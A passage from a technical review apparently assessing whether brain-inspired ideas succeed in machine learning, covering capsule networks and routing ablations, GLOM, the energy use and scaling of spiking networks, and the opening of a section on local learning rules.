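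Hinton said on *Machine Learning: How Did We Get Here?* that he withdrew as an author of the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* books at the last minute, because their main subject was backpropagation, which he thought a silly idea next to Boltzmann machines. "That was a mistake," he said. Hinton, one of the field's best researchers, had judged Boltzmann machines both more elegant and more like the brain, but today's models use backpropagation. A simplified form of the Boltzmann machine did help prepare deep networks for training in the 2000s, including some in the dropout experiments, and his work on Boltzmann machines earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

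### Outcomes and the division of credit

| Idea | Grounds for backing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | The brain, and logic | In use in leading models |
| Convolutional network | The brain for the layout, engineering for weight sharing | Useful in a niche, after dominating computer vision |
| Temporal-difference learning | Animal behaviour, and an analysis of the problem | Useful in a niche, chiefly games and control |
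| Experience replay | Efficient use of data; the brain later | Useful in a niche, as above |
| Attention | A bottleneck in translation; elegance, by a later account | In use in leading models |
| Dropout | Model averaging; the brain, a bank and sex, by later accounts | Once useful, mostly dropped from language models |
| Rectified linear unit | Faster training, and the brain | Once useful, absorbed into smoother versions |
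| Local response normalisation | The brain | Once useful, dropped |
| Boltzmann machine | Elegance and the brain, by a later account | Once useful, dropped |

Gershman is right about his two cases, but they don't settle the general question. He deliberately set aside the artificial neuron and other general ideas about neural computation to concentrate on more specific contributions. The neuron is machine learning's largest borrowing from the brain, so leaving it out makes the brain's contribution look smaller than it was. Hassabis and colleagues overstate that contribution because they collected successes and then looked for a biological origin for each. For dropout and experience replay, the earlier papers don't support the origins they chose.

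The ideas taken from the brain were mostly coarse: many simple units with adjustable connections, arranged in layers that respond to larger and larger patterns. The finer details did worse. Weight sharing succeeded even though it contradicted recordings from neurons, and response normalisation didn't last even though it matched them. Recurrence was replaced by a design that suited the available processors. We can't tell from a table of famous ideas whether coarse borrowings usually succeed, because most of the ones that failed have been forgotten.

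The advice to work harder on methods that seem central to the brain was right no more than half the time in these cases. It would have helped Hinton in 2004, when he gave up on dropout too early. But researchers spent years on recurrent networks for translation, and the largest gains came from adding attention and then removing the recurrence.

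## Capsule networks: experiments on why a favoured idea failed

Much of the evidence about why Hinton backed dropout and Boltzmann machines comes from his later recollections. But he and his colleagues published their reasons for backing capsule networks before anyone knew how well the networks would work. They argued from both human vision and the mathematics of viewpoint, so capsules test brain inspiration and elegance together.

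### Hinton's case

Convolutional networks usually contain pooling layers. The most common kind, max-pooling, divides the grid of responses to a feature into small patches and passes on only the strongest response in each. This preserves the information that the feature is present but loses its exact position. Hinton told Reddit users in 2014 that pooling was "a big mistake" and that its success was "a disaster", according to KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) reports that he objected to the loss of spatial information. Convolutional networks with pooling were already the best image-recognition systems, so his objection was a top-down belief that went against the data.

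Hinton thought that people see by parsing a scene into wholes and parts and judging where each part belongs relative to the whole. His favourite evidence comes from experiments on mental imagery that he published in 1979 and described again in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021). He asked people to imagine a cube balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above it, and to point to the other six corners. Most pointed to only four, arranged in a square halfway up. Hinton concluded that people understand a shape through a familiar frame of reference and lose track of its parts when they have to use another one.

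*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) gives the mathematical argument. A convolutional network's copied detectors deal only with changes of position. To deal with ten values each of rotation, size and shear in the same way, the network would need 1,000 versions of every detector, or a similarly steep increase in labelled data. But a change of viewpoint is a matrix multiplication, and the relation between a nose and its face stays the same from every angle, so a network that learned this relation once could apply it from any viewpoint. The paper doesn't call this elegant, but it is the kind of simple mathematical reason that the elegance heuristic favours.

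### How routing by agreement works

A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's direction represents properties of an object or part, such as its position, size and angle, and its length represents the probability that the thing is there at all. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a "squashing" function shortens each capsule's total input s without changing its direction:

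v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) × (s / |s|)

An input of length 2 comes out with length 0.8, and one of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01.

Capsules for parts vote on the wholes they might belong to. Each vote is the part's vector multiplied by a transformation matrix learned for that pairing of part and whole. In Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI*, the transcript of a 2020 interview with the podcast Eye on AI, Hinton gave the example of a possible eye and a possible nose that each predict where the face should be. If the predictions agree, there is probably a face.

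Routing by agreement decides how strongly each part should connect to each whole:

1. Every part starts with equal links, called coupling coefficients, to all the possible wholes.
2. Each whole adds up its votes, weighted by the links, and squashes the total.
3. The network multiplies each vote by the resulting vector, as attention multiplies a query by a key. This agreement goes into a running score for the link.
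4. A softmax turns each part's scores into new links that add up to 1, and the process repeats from step 2.

Suppose an image contains a circle and a triangle, which could be parts of a face or a car. Each shape's vote for the face's position is (2, 0). For the car's position, the circle's vote is (0, 2) and the triangle's is (2, 0), so the votes don't match. With all the links at 0.5, the weighted votes for the face add up to (2, 0), which is squashed to (0.8, 0). Those for the car add up to (1, 1), which is squashed to about (0.47, 0.47). Each shape's agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 with the face and 2 × 0.47 ≈ 0.94 with the car. The softmax therefore raises each shape's link to the face to 0.66 and lowers its link to the car to 0.34.

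| Pass | Each part's link to the face | Length of face capsule | Length of car capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Sabour and colleagues recommended three passes. They hoped the strong links in the finished network would form a different parse tree for each image.

### The 2017 results

Sabour and colleagues reported that their capsule network had an error rate of 0.25% on MNIST's 10,000 handwritten test digits, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with over four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% and 8.1%. They also trained both kinds of network on ordinary digits and tested them on affNIST, a set of slightly rotated, stretched or sheared digits. The capsule network classified 79% of these correctly and the convolutional network 66%.

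CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, was harder. An ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and colleagues blamed the varied backgrounds, because capsules tend to model everything in an image. They compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition at the start of the century, which had "fundamental representational reasons" in their favour but still needed many small insights before they could outperform rival methods.

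The ablation in "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" was an early sign that routing might add little. A network that makes only one pass never updates its links, so it effectively does no routing. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.34%, compared with 0.35% for a network that made three passes. Routing helped on MNIST only when a second network also had to redraw the digit from the capsule's vector. It then reduced the error rate from 0.29% to 0.25%, or by four digits in 10,000.

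### What happened when researchers removed the routing

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, tested five versions of routing, including the original. They compared each version with the same network using equal or slightly random links instead of routing. On CIFAR-10, only one version beat both replacements, and its lead of 0.15 percentage points was well within the variation between runs. Another version, based on attention, had an accuracy of 70.3% after three routing passes and 42.6% after ten, compared with 93.2% for equal links. Routing also failed to help on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys taken from many angles, which should have suited it.

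In two further experiments, Paik and colleagues found that the networks barely depended on routing. When they trained networks with routing but tested them with equal or random links, accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Shuffling the units into arbitrary capsules before training did no harm either, although each capsule was supposed to describe one object. Most of these experiments put the capsules on top of a 34-layer convolutional network, which may have left little for the capsules to contribute, but results were no better with a two-layer network.

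Part of the trouble is in the routing formula. If c is a part's link to one whole and a is the agreement, each pass gives

new c = c × eᵃ / (sum of c × eᵃ over all the wholes).

A link with above-average agreement grows, which pulls the whole's vector towards that part's vote and raises the agreement again. The links stop changing only if all the surviving ones have exactly equal agreement, which is very unlikely, or if one link has all the weight. In the example of the circle and the triangle, a fourth pass would start with the link to the face at 0.97. Paik and colleagues observed this polarisation in practice. Routing assigns each part to a single whole even when the image is ambiguous, and more passes only make the network more confident.

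Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) examined whether the 2017 baselines had been good enough in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*. The affNIST baseline used smaller filters than the capsule network. When Gu and colleagues gave the capsule network filters of the baseline's size, its affNIST score dropped from 79% to 70%, although it also became slightly worse at ordinary digits. They also built a simple convolutional network with large filters and global average pooling, which replaces each feature's grid of responses with its average. This network scored 94.1% with fewer than half the capsule network's weights. Global average pooling made it robust, even though this method discards more information about position than the max-pooling Hinton had called a mistake.

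Overlapping digits were a better case for routing, as this comparison of accuracy with and without it shows:

| Test | With routing | Equal links |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no redrawing (Sabour and colleagues) | 99.65% | 99.66% |
| MNIST, with redrawing (Sabour and colleagues) | 99.75% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10, original routing, three passes (Paik and colleagues) | 88.4% | 90.9% |
| smallNORB, original routing, three passes (Paik and colleagues) | 91.1% | 91.9% |
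| affNIST (Gu and colleagues) | 79% | 81.8% |
| Overlapping digits (Sabour and colleagues) | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| Overlapping digits (Gu and colleagues) | 93.3% | 90.1% |

Two teams found that routing gave a gain of two or three points on overlapping digits, where the network has to do what Hinton designed routing for and decide which strokes belong to which digit. But a convolutional network with large filters and ordinary fully connected layers scored 97.1%, against 95.2% for the capsule network. A different network won on affNIST, and global average pooling did badly on overlapping digits. Gu and colleagues acknowledged that they had found no single convolutional network that beat capsules at everything. They also found that squashing and redrawing were useful, and that both worked in convolutional networks without capsules.

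### The missing parse tree

A capsule network could still be useful if it built the promised parse tree, because people could then see how it had interpreted an image. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for the tree in 121 architectures of different depths and sizes. They measured how much a capsule's links changed from image to image. In one five-layer network trained on digits, a capsule in the middle layers had 16 possible parents but in effect used fewer than two. Once a capsule was active, its route was almost fixed, so the network applied nearly the same tree to every image. The lowest capsules were also active for every image, so they couldn't represent parts that only some images have. Distorting an image also changed the lengths of the capsules' vectors, which should have stayed the same because the objects were still there.

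Many capsules had stopped working altogether. In the fourth layer of the same network, 63% were dead, meaning that their output stayed near zero whatever the image. In other experiments the figure reached 84%. Mitterreiter and colleagues explain this with two gradients, which measure how a small change in each quantity would affect the loss L. If u is a capsule's output, W is one of its transformation matrices and û = Wu is the resulting vote, then, leaving out the order of multiplication,

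gradient for W = (gradient for û) × u

gradient for u = sum over the wholes of (gradient for û) × W.

Backpropagation updates the matrix in proportion to the capsule's output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to the matrix. When both are close to zero, neither receives a large enough update to recover. The top layer avoids this problem because the loss acts on it directly. Adding layers therefore adds dead capsules, but a parse tree with many levels needs many layers.

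Replacing the routing method didn't fix this. In *Vanishing Activations*, Everett, Zhong and Leontidis (2023) tested three later designs, one of which Leontidis had helped invent, with one to ten extra capsule layers. Deeper networks had more dead capsules. A ten-layer network trained to distinguish ten dog breeds started with both active and inactive capsules, but after 50 passes through the data every capsule was dead. Its accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. In the most robust design, each capsule determined its own links without checking for agreement, but even that design gained nothing from extra layers.

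The best accuracy for any capsule network on the much larger ImageNet was 60.07%, according to Mitterreiter and colleagues. The best transformer scored 90.88% and the best convolutional network 90.02%. The capsule network dates from 2019 and its rivals were the strongest large systems of 2021 and 2022, so the comparison is uneven. Still, 60% is close to what Hinton's group had achieved with dropout in 2012.

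### Whether the idea or the implementation failed

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the 2017 network doesn't do what the concept of a capsule requires, so its failure can't show that parsing images into parts is a bad idea. The inference is valid, and Everett and colleagues add that capsules still had the best results on some small tests of unfamiliar viewpoints. But Mitterreiter and colleagues also point out that nobody has defined a capsule formally. Without a definition, a supporter can say that any network that fails wasn't a true capsule network. A researcher who used elegance and brain inspiration to choose a project in 2017 would still have had to build some implementation, as dozens of teams tried to do.

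The hardware defence has better evidence. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, tried to run capsules efficiently on the specialised chips that nearly all machine learning researchers use. Engineers had hand-tuned the chips' software for a few common operations, such as ordinary convolution, and capsules didn't fit any of them. The fastest workaround copied and rearranged about 100 times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard argued that such inflexibility was holding back new ideas in general.

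Some of the computational burden comes from capsules themselves, however. Connecting 100 capsules to 100 others, with 16 numbers in each, takes 10,000 separate matrices and 2.56 million weights. A transformer applies the same few matrices to every item, so its number of weights doesn't grow with the number of items. Although slow software can explain why nobody trained an enormous capsule network, it can't explain why equal links beat routing in the small networks that people did train.

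Under the scoring rules, capsules count as not adopted, so they are evidence against both heuristics. One case can't establish a likelihood ratio, but this one does show the harm a top-down belief can do. Hinton's belief gave him a reason to keep working on capsules when convolutional networks were performing better, and capsules' early gains over weak baselines seemed to confirm it.

### Set transformers and GLOM

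Hinton changed the design before most of these experiments appeared. In the Eye on AI interview, which Synced reprinted, he said that his group had expected supervised training, in which people label every image, to be an easy way to get capsules working. But a circle might be an eye, a wheel or a doorknob, so it had to vote for many kinds of object, and nearly all the votes each object received were wrong. Routing was supposed to send the wrong votes elsewhere, but it was complicated to get working. In the stacked capsule autoencoder of 2019, he and his colleagues used a set transformer, a transformer for unordered collections, so that each part's vote took the other parts into account. A suitably placed triangle beside a circle could strengthen the circle's vote for an eye. The network learned mostly without labels, by finding wholes that could predict their parts. In Gu and colleagues'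 comparison, it scored 92.2% on affNIST, much better than the original capsules but still below the simple convolutional network.

By February 2021 Hinton had accepted that capsules hadn't scaled to larger datasets. He wrote that they lacked the signature of really practical ideas, such as transformers, "which just want to work". He blamed the decision to give each type of part its own capsule. If a car headlight and an eye share a capsule, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't reuse what they have in common. Attention meets his new standard for a good idea, since it worked on Bahdanau's first try, but dropout would have failed it in 2004.

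GLOM, the replacement Hinton proposed in the same paper, gives every location in an image an identical column of networks. Each column holds several vectors, which might represent a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. At each step, a vector becomes a weighted average of four things: a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, its own previous value, and similar vectors at the same level nearby. Locations on the same nose should gradually settle on the same nose vector, forming what he called an island, and the islands at all the levels make up the parse tree. GLOM doesn't have to assign each part to a parent, so there is no routing. Hinton took the design partly from biology, where every cell carries the whole genome, and partly from a theorem about building complicated functions out of simple ones. He called GLOM an "imaginary system", and he was again arguing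 from both nature and mathematics before he had a result.

*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) describes eGLOM, a small working version of GLOM for drawings made of ellipses. Hinton listed his main contributions in a June 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh. He included Boltzmann machines, which he called "a great idea that never worked that well", but not capsules or GLOM. He also said that every new way of displaying what happens inside a neural network had shown him that his beliefs about it were wrong. He wasn't talking about capsules, but the remark fits the search for the parse tree fairly well.

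Modi and Rawat (2026) say in *Modern GLOM* that a full version of GLOM is still elusive. Their earlier attempt relied on learning from a large network that others had trained. When they trained it only to classify images, its vectors collapsed towards a single value, and it failed completely to label the parts of an image. They now propose "canonical locks", in which the vectors for a part and its whole may both rotate but keep a constant angle between them. They report that the new system can learn from a single training example and label the parts of an image, but they leave the measurements to a later paper. Until those appear, capsules and GLOM both remain in the "not adopted" category.

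## Spiking networks: comparisons of energy use and scaling

Capsules were based on a guess about how people parse a scene, whereas spiking neural networks copy a much better established feature of the brain. Most neurons in the brain communicate by spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all much alike, so at any moment a neuron either fires or doesn't. A unit in an ordinary artificial network instead passes on a number such as 0.37. It is much less clear that artificial networks gain anything from spikes than that the brain uses them.

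Supporters make two independent claims about spiking networks. The first is that they will be more capable because they compute more like the brain. According to *Sustainable AI* (Fono, Singh and colleagues, 2025), Wolfgang Maass called them the "third generation" of neural networks in the 1990s and showed that they had an advantage on some small, biologically relevant problems. The second claim is that they will use less energy. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and it runs on about 20 watts.

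### How a spiking neuron works and learns

The most common model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total u, called the membrane potential, which rises when spikes arrive and leaks away between them:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + I(t)

I(t) is the incoming current, u_rest is the value to which the potential returns when there is no input, and a larger τ means a slower leak. On a computer, time usually advances in steps. With u_rest set to 0, the update becomes

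u(t) = βu(t−1) + Σ wⱼsⱼ(t),

where β is the fraction of the potential that survives each step, wⱼ is the weight of the connection from input j, and sⱼ(t) is 1 if that input has just fired and 0 if it hasn't. When u reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires and resets, often by subtracting θ from u.

Suppose β = 0.5, θ = 1 and the inputs add 0.6 at every step. The potential goes from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the neuron fires on the third step and keeps 0.05. If the same inputs arrive only every other step, the potential never gets above 0.8 and the neuron never fires. The neuron's output therefore depends on when its inputs arrive, which isn't true of an ordinary unit. A spiking network can represent a number by how many times a neuron fires (rate coding) or by how soon it first fires.

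The firing threshold makes spiking networks hard to train with backpropagation. A small change to a weight usually moves a neuron's potential slightly without carrying it across the threshold, so the output stays the same and its derivative is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps and the derivative is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together, so the zeros make the gradient zero and the weights don't get updated.

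Surrogate gradients get round this by using real spikes to compute the network's output, but calculating the gradients as if each neuron had a smooth response. If that response is an arctangent curve, its derivative at a distance x from the threshold is 1/(1 + x²), which is 1 at the threshold, 0.5 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 3. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just did, therefore get the strongest learning signal. According to Fono and colleagues, researchers have chosen these curves mostly by experiment, with little theory behind them. Training also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to work backwards through every time step as well as every layer.

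The alternative, conversion, is to train an ordinary network and then use its weights in a spiking one, where firing rates stand in for the original activations. Over five time steps, for example, three spikes represent 0.6. Some researchers prefer local rules that adjust a connection according to the order in which the neurons at its two ends fire. But Fono and colleagues say that the best results on ordinary digital hardware come from training methods borrowed from conventional networks.

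### Counting the energy

The usual energy claim starts from arithmetic. For each connection, an ordinary network multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the result to a total, which is called a multiply-accumulate. A spike always counts as 1, so a spiking network only has to add the weight. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, a benchmark for spiking versions of the transformer, use standard estimates of 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiply-accumulate and 0.9 for an addition. If a spiking network runs for four time steps and 20% of its neurons fire at each step, the apparent saving is

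4.6 / (4 × 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 6.4.

This comparison is unfair in two ways. The 4.6 picojoules are for an ordinary network that uses 32-bit numbers, but engineers who care about energy round those numbers to a few bits, which is called quantisation. The calculation also leaves out memory, and on specialised chips, moving data uses more energy than arithmetic. A spiking neuron has to store its potential precisely, then read and rewrite it at every time step.

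Shen and colleagues estimated the energy for three versions of a transformer with about 30 million weights:

| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Quantised | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking version uses the least energy for arithmetic, but it uses over 30 times as much for memory as the quantised version and about 4% more in total. It still uses far less than the 32-bit version, so a paper that compared only the spiking and 32-bit versions would report a large saving.

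Their memory figures don't include fetching the weights. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) included the energy for this in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, along with the energy used to send signals between a chip's cores. They compared each rate-coded spiking network with a quantised non-spiking network that had the same layout, the same weight precision and just enough bits to represent the same number of output values per unit. A neuron that can fire up to T times has T + 1 possible outputs, which an ordinary unit can represent in log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. Five time steps therefore correspond to three bits, and 15 steps to four.

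Sending spikes individually also takes a lot of energy, because each one carries information about its destination. Yan and colleagues estimate 3 picojoules per bit, based on figures reported for Intel's Loihi chip, compared with 0.25 for data sent in an orderly stream. On those assumptions, a large spiking layer with 8-bit weights saves energy only if its firing rate is below about 30% with one time step, or 8% with three. With five steps and 4-bit weights, the limit is 5.7%. An earlier version of the paper gave 6.4%, which some critics still quote. The 5.7% limit depends heavily on the hardware. Changing the energy needed to move data by half in either direction shifts the limit to anywhere between 3.4% and 10.8%.

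Yan and colleagues then measured how often real networks fire and put those rates into their model:

| Network and task | Time steps | Firing rate | Energy compared with quantised twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 7 | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 photographs | 3 | 7.1% | 1.26 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
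| Transformer, sentiment of sentences | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
| Transformer, sentiment of sentences | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

The limits are only a guide. A spiking version of VGG16, a convolutional network, used more energy on CIFAR-100 than its non-spiking equivalent at a firing rate of 7.1%, partly because the non-spiking network had more zeros to skip than the calculation of the limits assumed.

Spiking transformers do badly on energy use because their neurons fire so often that sending a bit for every time step takes less energy than sending each spike separately. With 15 time steps, the spiking network sends 15 bits where its twin sends four, so the ratio is 3.75, almost exactly the figure in the table. The estimated ratio for a spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, is 3.79. With a single time step, the sentiment classifier matches its twin's energy use, but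 its accuracy falls from 90% to 67%.

Spiking networks can become more energy-efficient than non-spiking ones if sending a spike takes less energy. On Loihi, sending a bit as a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending it in a stream. At that ratio, the spiking network used less energy than its non-spiking counterpart for only one of 12 versions of VGG16. It used less for 11 versions when the ratio was four, and for all 12 when spiked and streamed bits took the same energy. Several research groups are designing chips to reduce the energy needed to send a spike.

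Another option is to let each neuron fire at most once and represent its value by when it fires. Yan and colleagues estimated that this would save energy in seven of the 12 cases, but they based the estimate on recorded activations and didn't train networks to work this way. When Shen and colleagues encoded input images by the time of the first spike, the accuracy of one spiking transformer on CIFAR-10 fell from 95% to 82%.

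### Neuromorphic chips and their niches

Neuromorphic chips suit spiking networks better than ordinary processors do. They keep memory close to the circuits that use it, and much of the chip can stay idle until a spike arrives. In measurements on small tasks, real chips have used impressively little energy. In 2014 IBM reported that TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons, used 63 milliwatts while processing video at 30 frames a second. In 2018 Peter Blouw and colleagues tested a network that detects a spoken keyword. The neuromorphic chip Loihi used less energy per decision than a conventional processor, a graphics processor and two low-power devices, at similar accuracy.

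Such measurements avoid the guesswork in an energy model, but Fono and colleagues warn that they are hard to generalise because each covers one application on particular machines. They also compare whole systems, so if Loihi uses less energy than a graphics processor, the reason could be the spikes, the placement of Loihi's memory, or the graphics processor's inefficiency at detecting a single spoken word.

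Spiking networks are best suited to tasks where little happens most of the time, such as detecting a spoken keyword or processing data from an event camera. The camera's pixels report only changes in brightness, so its output already resembles a stream of spikes. Fono and colleagues say that spiking networks are competitive with ordinary ones on such data, and that low-power analog chips can also suit spiking networks.

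A data centre that runs language models is almost the opposite, because it processes many requests together and can fetch a weight once and use it many times. In the model of Yan and colleagues, this nearly eliminates the energy used to fetch weights but not the energy used to send activations, where the spiking network is at a disadvantage.

The brain stores its connection strengths at the connections themselves, so it doesn't have to fetch them. Its spikes may save energy only when combined with that arrangement. If so, running a spiking network on a machine with separate memory copies a feature of the brain without the conditions that make it useful. In a related defence of spiking networks, Fono and colleagues argue that comparisons on hardware that can run both spiking and ordinary networks may favour the ordinary ones, and are therefore inconclusive.

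### Spiking language models trained from scratch

Better hardware wouldn't make a spiking network more capable, and early results on language tasks were poor. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The ordinary transformer BERT averaged 79.6. A version with plain leaky integrate-and-fire neurons averaged 34.6 and scored zero on three of the eight tests. SpikeLM averaged 76.5, but its spikes can be positive or negative, and it keeps the softmax and other non-spiking parts of a transformer.

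Shen and colleagues found something similar in spiking transformers for images. They froze the weights that produce the queries and keys at random values, so the networks could no longer learn where to attend. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in one of three networks and fell by at most about 0.3 points in the others, while an ordinary vision transformer lost 2.4 points. Cutting the convolutional layers at the front of the spiking networks from four to one lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points. Learned attention, the part that gave these designs their name, therefore contributed very little to accuracy, as did routing in capsule networks.

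*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) is a better test of whether spiking models catch up as they grow. It uses the design of SpikeGPT, which adds spikes to RWKV, a recurrent language model. The researchers trained models with 58 million to 1.04 billion weights at four compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and divided each budget in several ways between model size and training text. Each budget has a best model size, because a model that is too small can't learn enough and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text.

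The best number of weights N and the best amount of text D grew with compute C as

N ∝ C^0.556 and D ∝ C^0.444.

The best use of ten times the compute is therefore a model about 3.6 times as large, trained on 2.8 times as much text. For ordinary transformers both exponents are about 0.5. Most of the difference probably comes from how the weights are counted, since the exponent for N rises to 0.75 if the count excludes the tables that represent the vocabulary. The estimate for N is also rough because it uses only four compute budgets, and leaving one out gives values between 0.53 and 0.62. Spiking doesn't seem to change how a developer should divide a compute budget between model size and text.

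It does change how much the budget buys. Saunders and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV without spikes and with a transformer, using the same data and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. This gave them matched baselines and let them separate the cost of spikes from the cost of using RWKV. The table gives the lowest loss at each budget, in units called nats:

| Compute | Transformer | RWKV | Spiking RWKV | Cost of RWKV | Cost of spikes |
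|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.168 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.166 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.151 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.164 | 0.225 |

At the largest compute budget, spikes raised the loss by 0.225, which means the spiking model typically gave the correct next word fragment about 20% less probability than the same design without spikes. It also did slightly worse than a transformer trained with a tenth of the compute. On this evidence, spiking does not deliver the promised gain in capability, at least for language models of this size.

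The trend is more encouraging for spiking, because the gap in loss between spiking and ordinary models shrank by about 0.075 nats with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the gap would close at about 10²² operations, a modest amount of compute for a commercial language model. But that is a thousand times more than the largest comparison used, and the gap could easily level off before then. Saunders and colleagues trained one spiking model with 2.4 billion weights at 10²⁰ operations, and its loss of 2.76 was close to the predicted 2.74. They trained no ordinary models with that much compute, so nobody knows whether the gap kept shrinking.

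In the same experiments, training a spiking language model for longer improved its predictions but reduced the sparsity that was supposed to save energy. Neurons fired more often in models trained on more text relative to their size, and the rate levelled off at about 36%. That is above even the 30% limit that Yan and colleagues calculated for a single time step, although their chip model may not fit this design exactly.

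### SpikingBrain 2.0

The most capable spiking language models are not trained from scratch. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B, a transformer that Alibaba had already trained. They replaced most of its attention with forms that need less computation because they use only selected parts of the text or a compressed summary of it. They kept most of the original weights and trained the new model partly by making it imitate Qwen3. This training used 14 billion tokens (words or word fragments), whereas Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion.

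After training on only 3 billion tokens, the converted model had recovered 96% of Qwen3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It could hardly have learned that much from so little text, so most of its knowledge must have come from Qwen3. Spikes were added only after training. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen3 averaged 65.9, while the converted model averaged 63.9 without spikes and 63.5 with them. The converted model fell further behind Qwen3 on hard reasoning. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3's reasoning version scored 77% and SpikingBrain's scored 33%, which rose to 47% after more training to imitate Qwen3.

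SpikingBrain 2.0 produces its first word ten times sooner than Qwen3 when the input has 4 million tokens. The speedup comes from its new forms of attention, and Pan and colleagues measured it on ordinary graphics processors without spikes. They call the attention "brain-analogous" because it is selective, but that is a very loose resemblance to the brain.

The spikes are closer to computer arithmetic than to biology. Pan and colleagues round each activation to an 8-bit integer and treat its binary digits as a sequence of spikes, so 5, or 101 in binary, becomes spike, no spike, spike. This avoids the main weakness of rate coding, which would need five spikes for the same number. But engineers already use circuits that process ordinary quantised networks one binary digit at a time, and Yan and colleagues count such a circuit as a rival to spiking. The model neurons also lack the leak of biological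 neurons.

In simulation, a circuit built for these spikes drew 317 milliwatts, compared with 593 for a circuit that does ordinary 8-bit multiplication, and took up 71% less area. But power is energy per second, and the spiking circuit takes in each number one digit at a time. If it needs more than about twice as long to do the same work, it uses more energy. Nobody has yet measured SpikingBrain 2.0 on a real neuromorphic chip.

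Ishikawa (2025), in *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks*, argues that the reliance on conversion shows how hard it is for spiking networks to replace ordinary ones. Conversion is a weaker sign of failure than Ishikawa suggests, because developers also convert transformers into more efficient designs that have no spikes. But because SpikingBrain was converted, its scores can't count as evidence that spikes make a network more capable. Under the scoring rules, spiking networks are useful in the niche of low-power sensing, and no leading language model uses them.

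## Controlled tests of other brain-inspired designs and learning rules

Instead of changing the signals that pass between units, as spiking networks do, some researchers have kept ordinary units and borrowed other features of the brain, such as a way of learning, a split between slow and fast processing, or the wiring of one brain region. Researchers have tested several of these ideas by either removing the brain-inspired part or training a rival model under the same conditions.

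### Why backpropagation looks wrong for a brain

The backward pass of backpropagation computes an error signal δ for each layer:

δ(layer) = Wᵀ δ(next layer) × σ′

W is the table of weights leading to the next layer, Wᵀ is the same table used in the opposite direction, and σ′ is the slope of the units' response. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity at its input times the error at its output.

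In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) summarises why few neuroscientists think the brain uses backpropagation. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so sending errors backward would require a second set of connections with exactly the same strengths as the first, and there is no evidence of such precise symmetry. Backpropagation also makes the error in an early layer depend on the output of the whole network, and it separates learning from use, which brains probably don't do.

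The simplest local alternative to backpropagation is Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection strengthens when the neurons it joins are active together. *Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* (Schmidgall, Achterberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is unstable, because a stronger connection makes the two neurons more correlated, which strengthens it again. The basic rule also uses no information about whether the network's answer was right. The three methods below supply that information without backpropagation.

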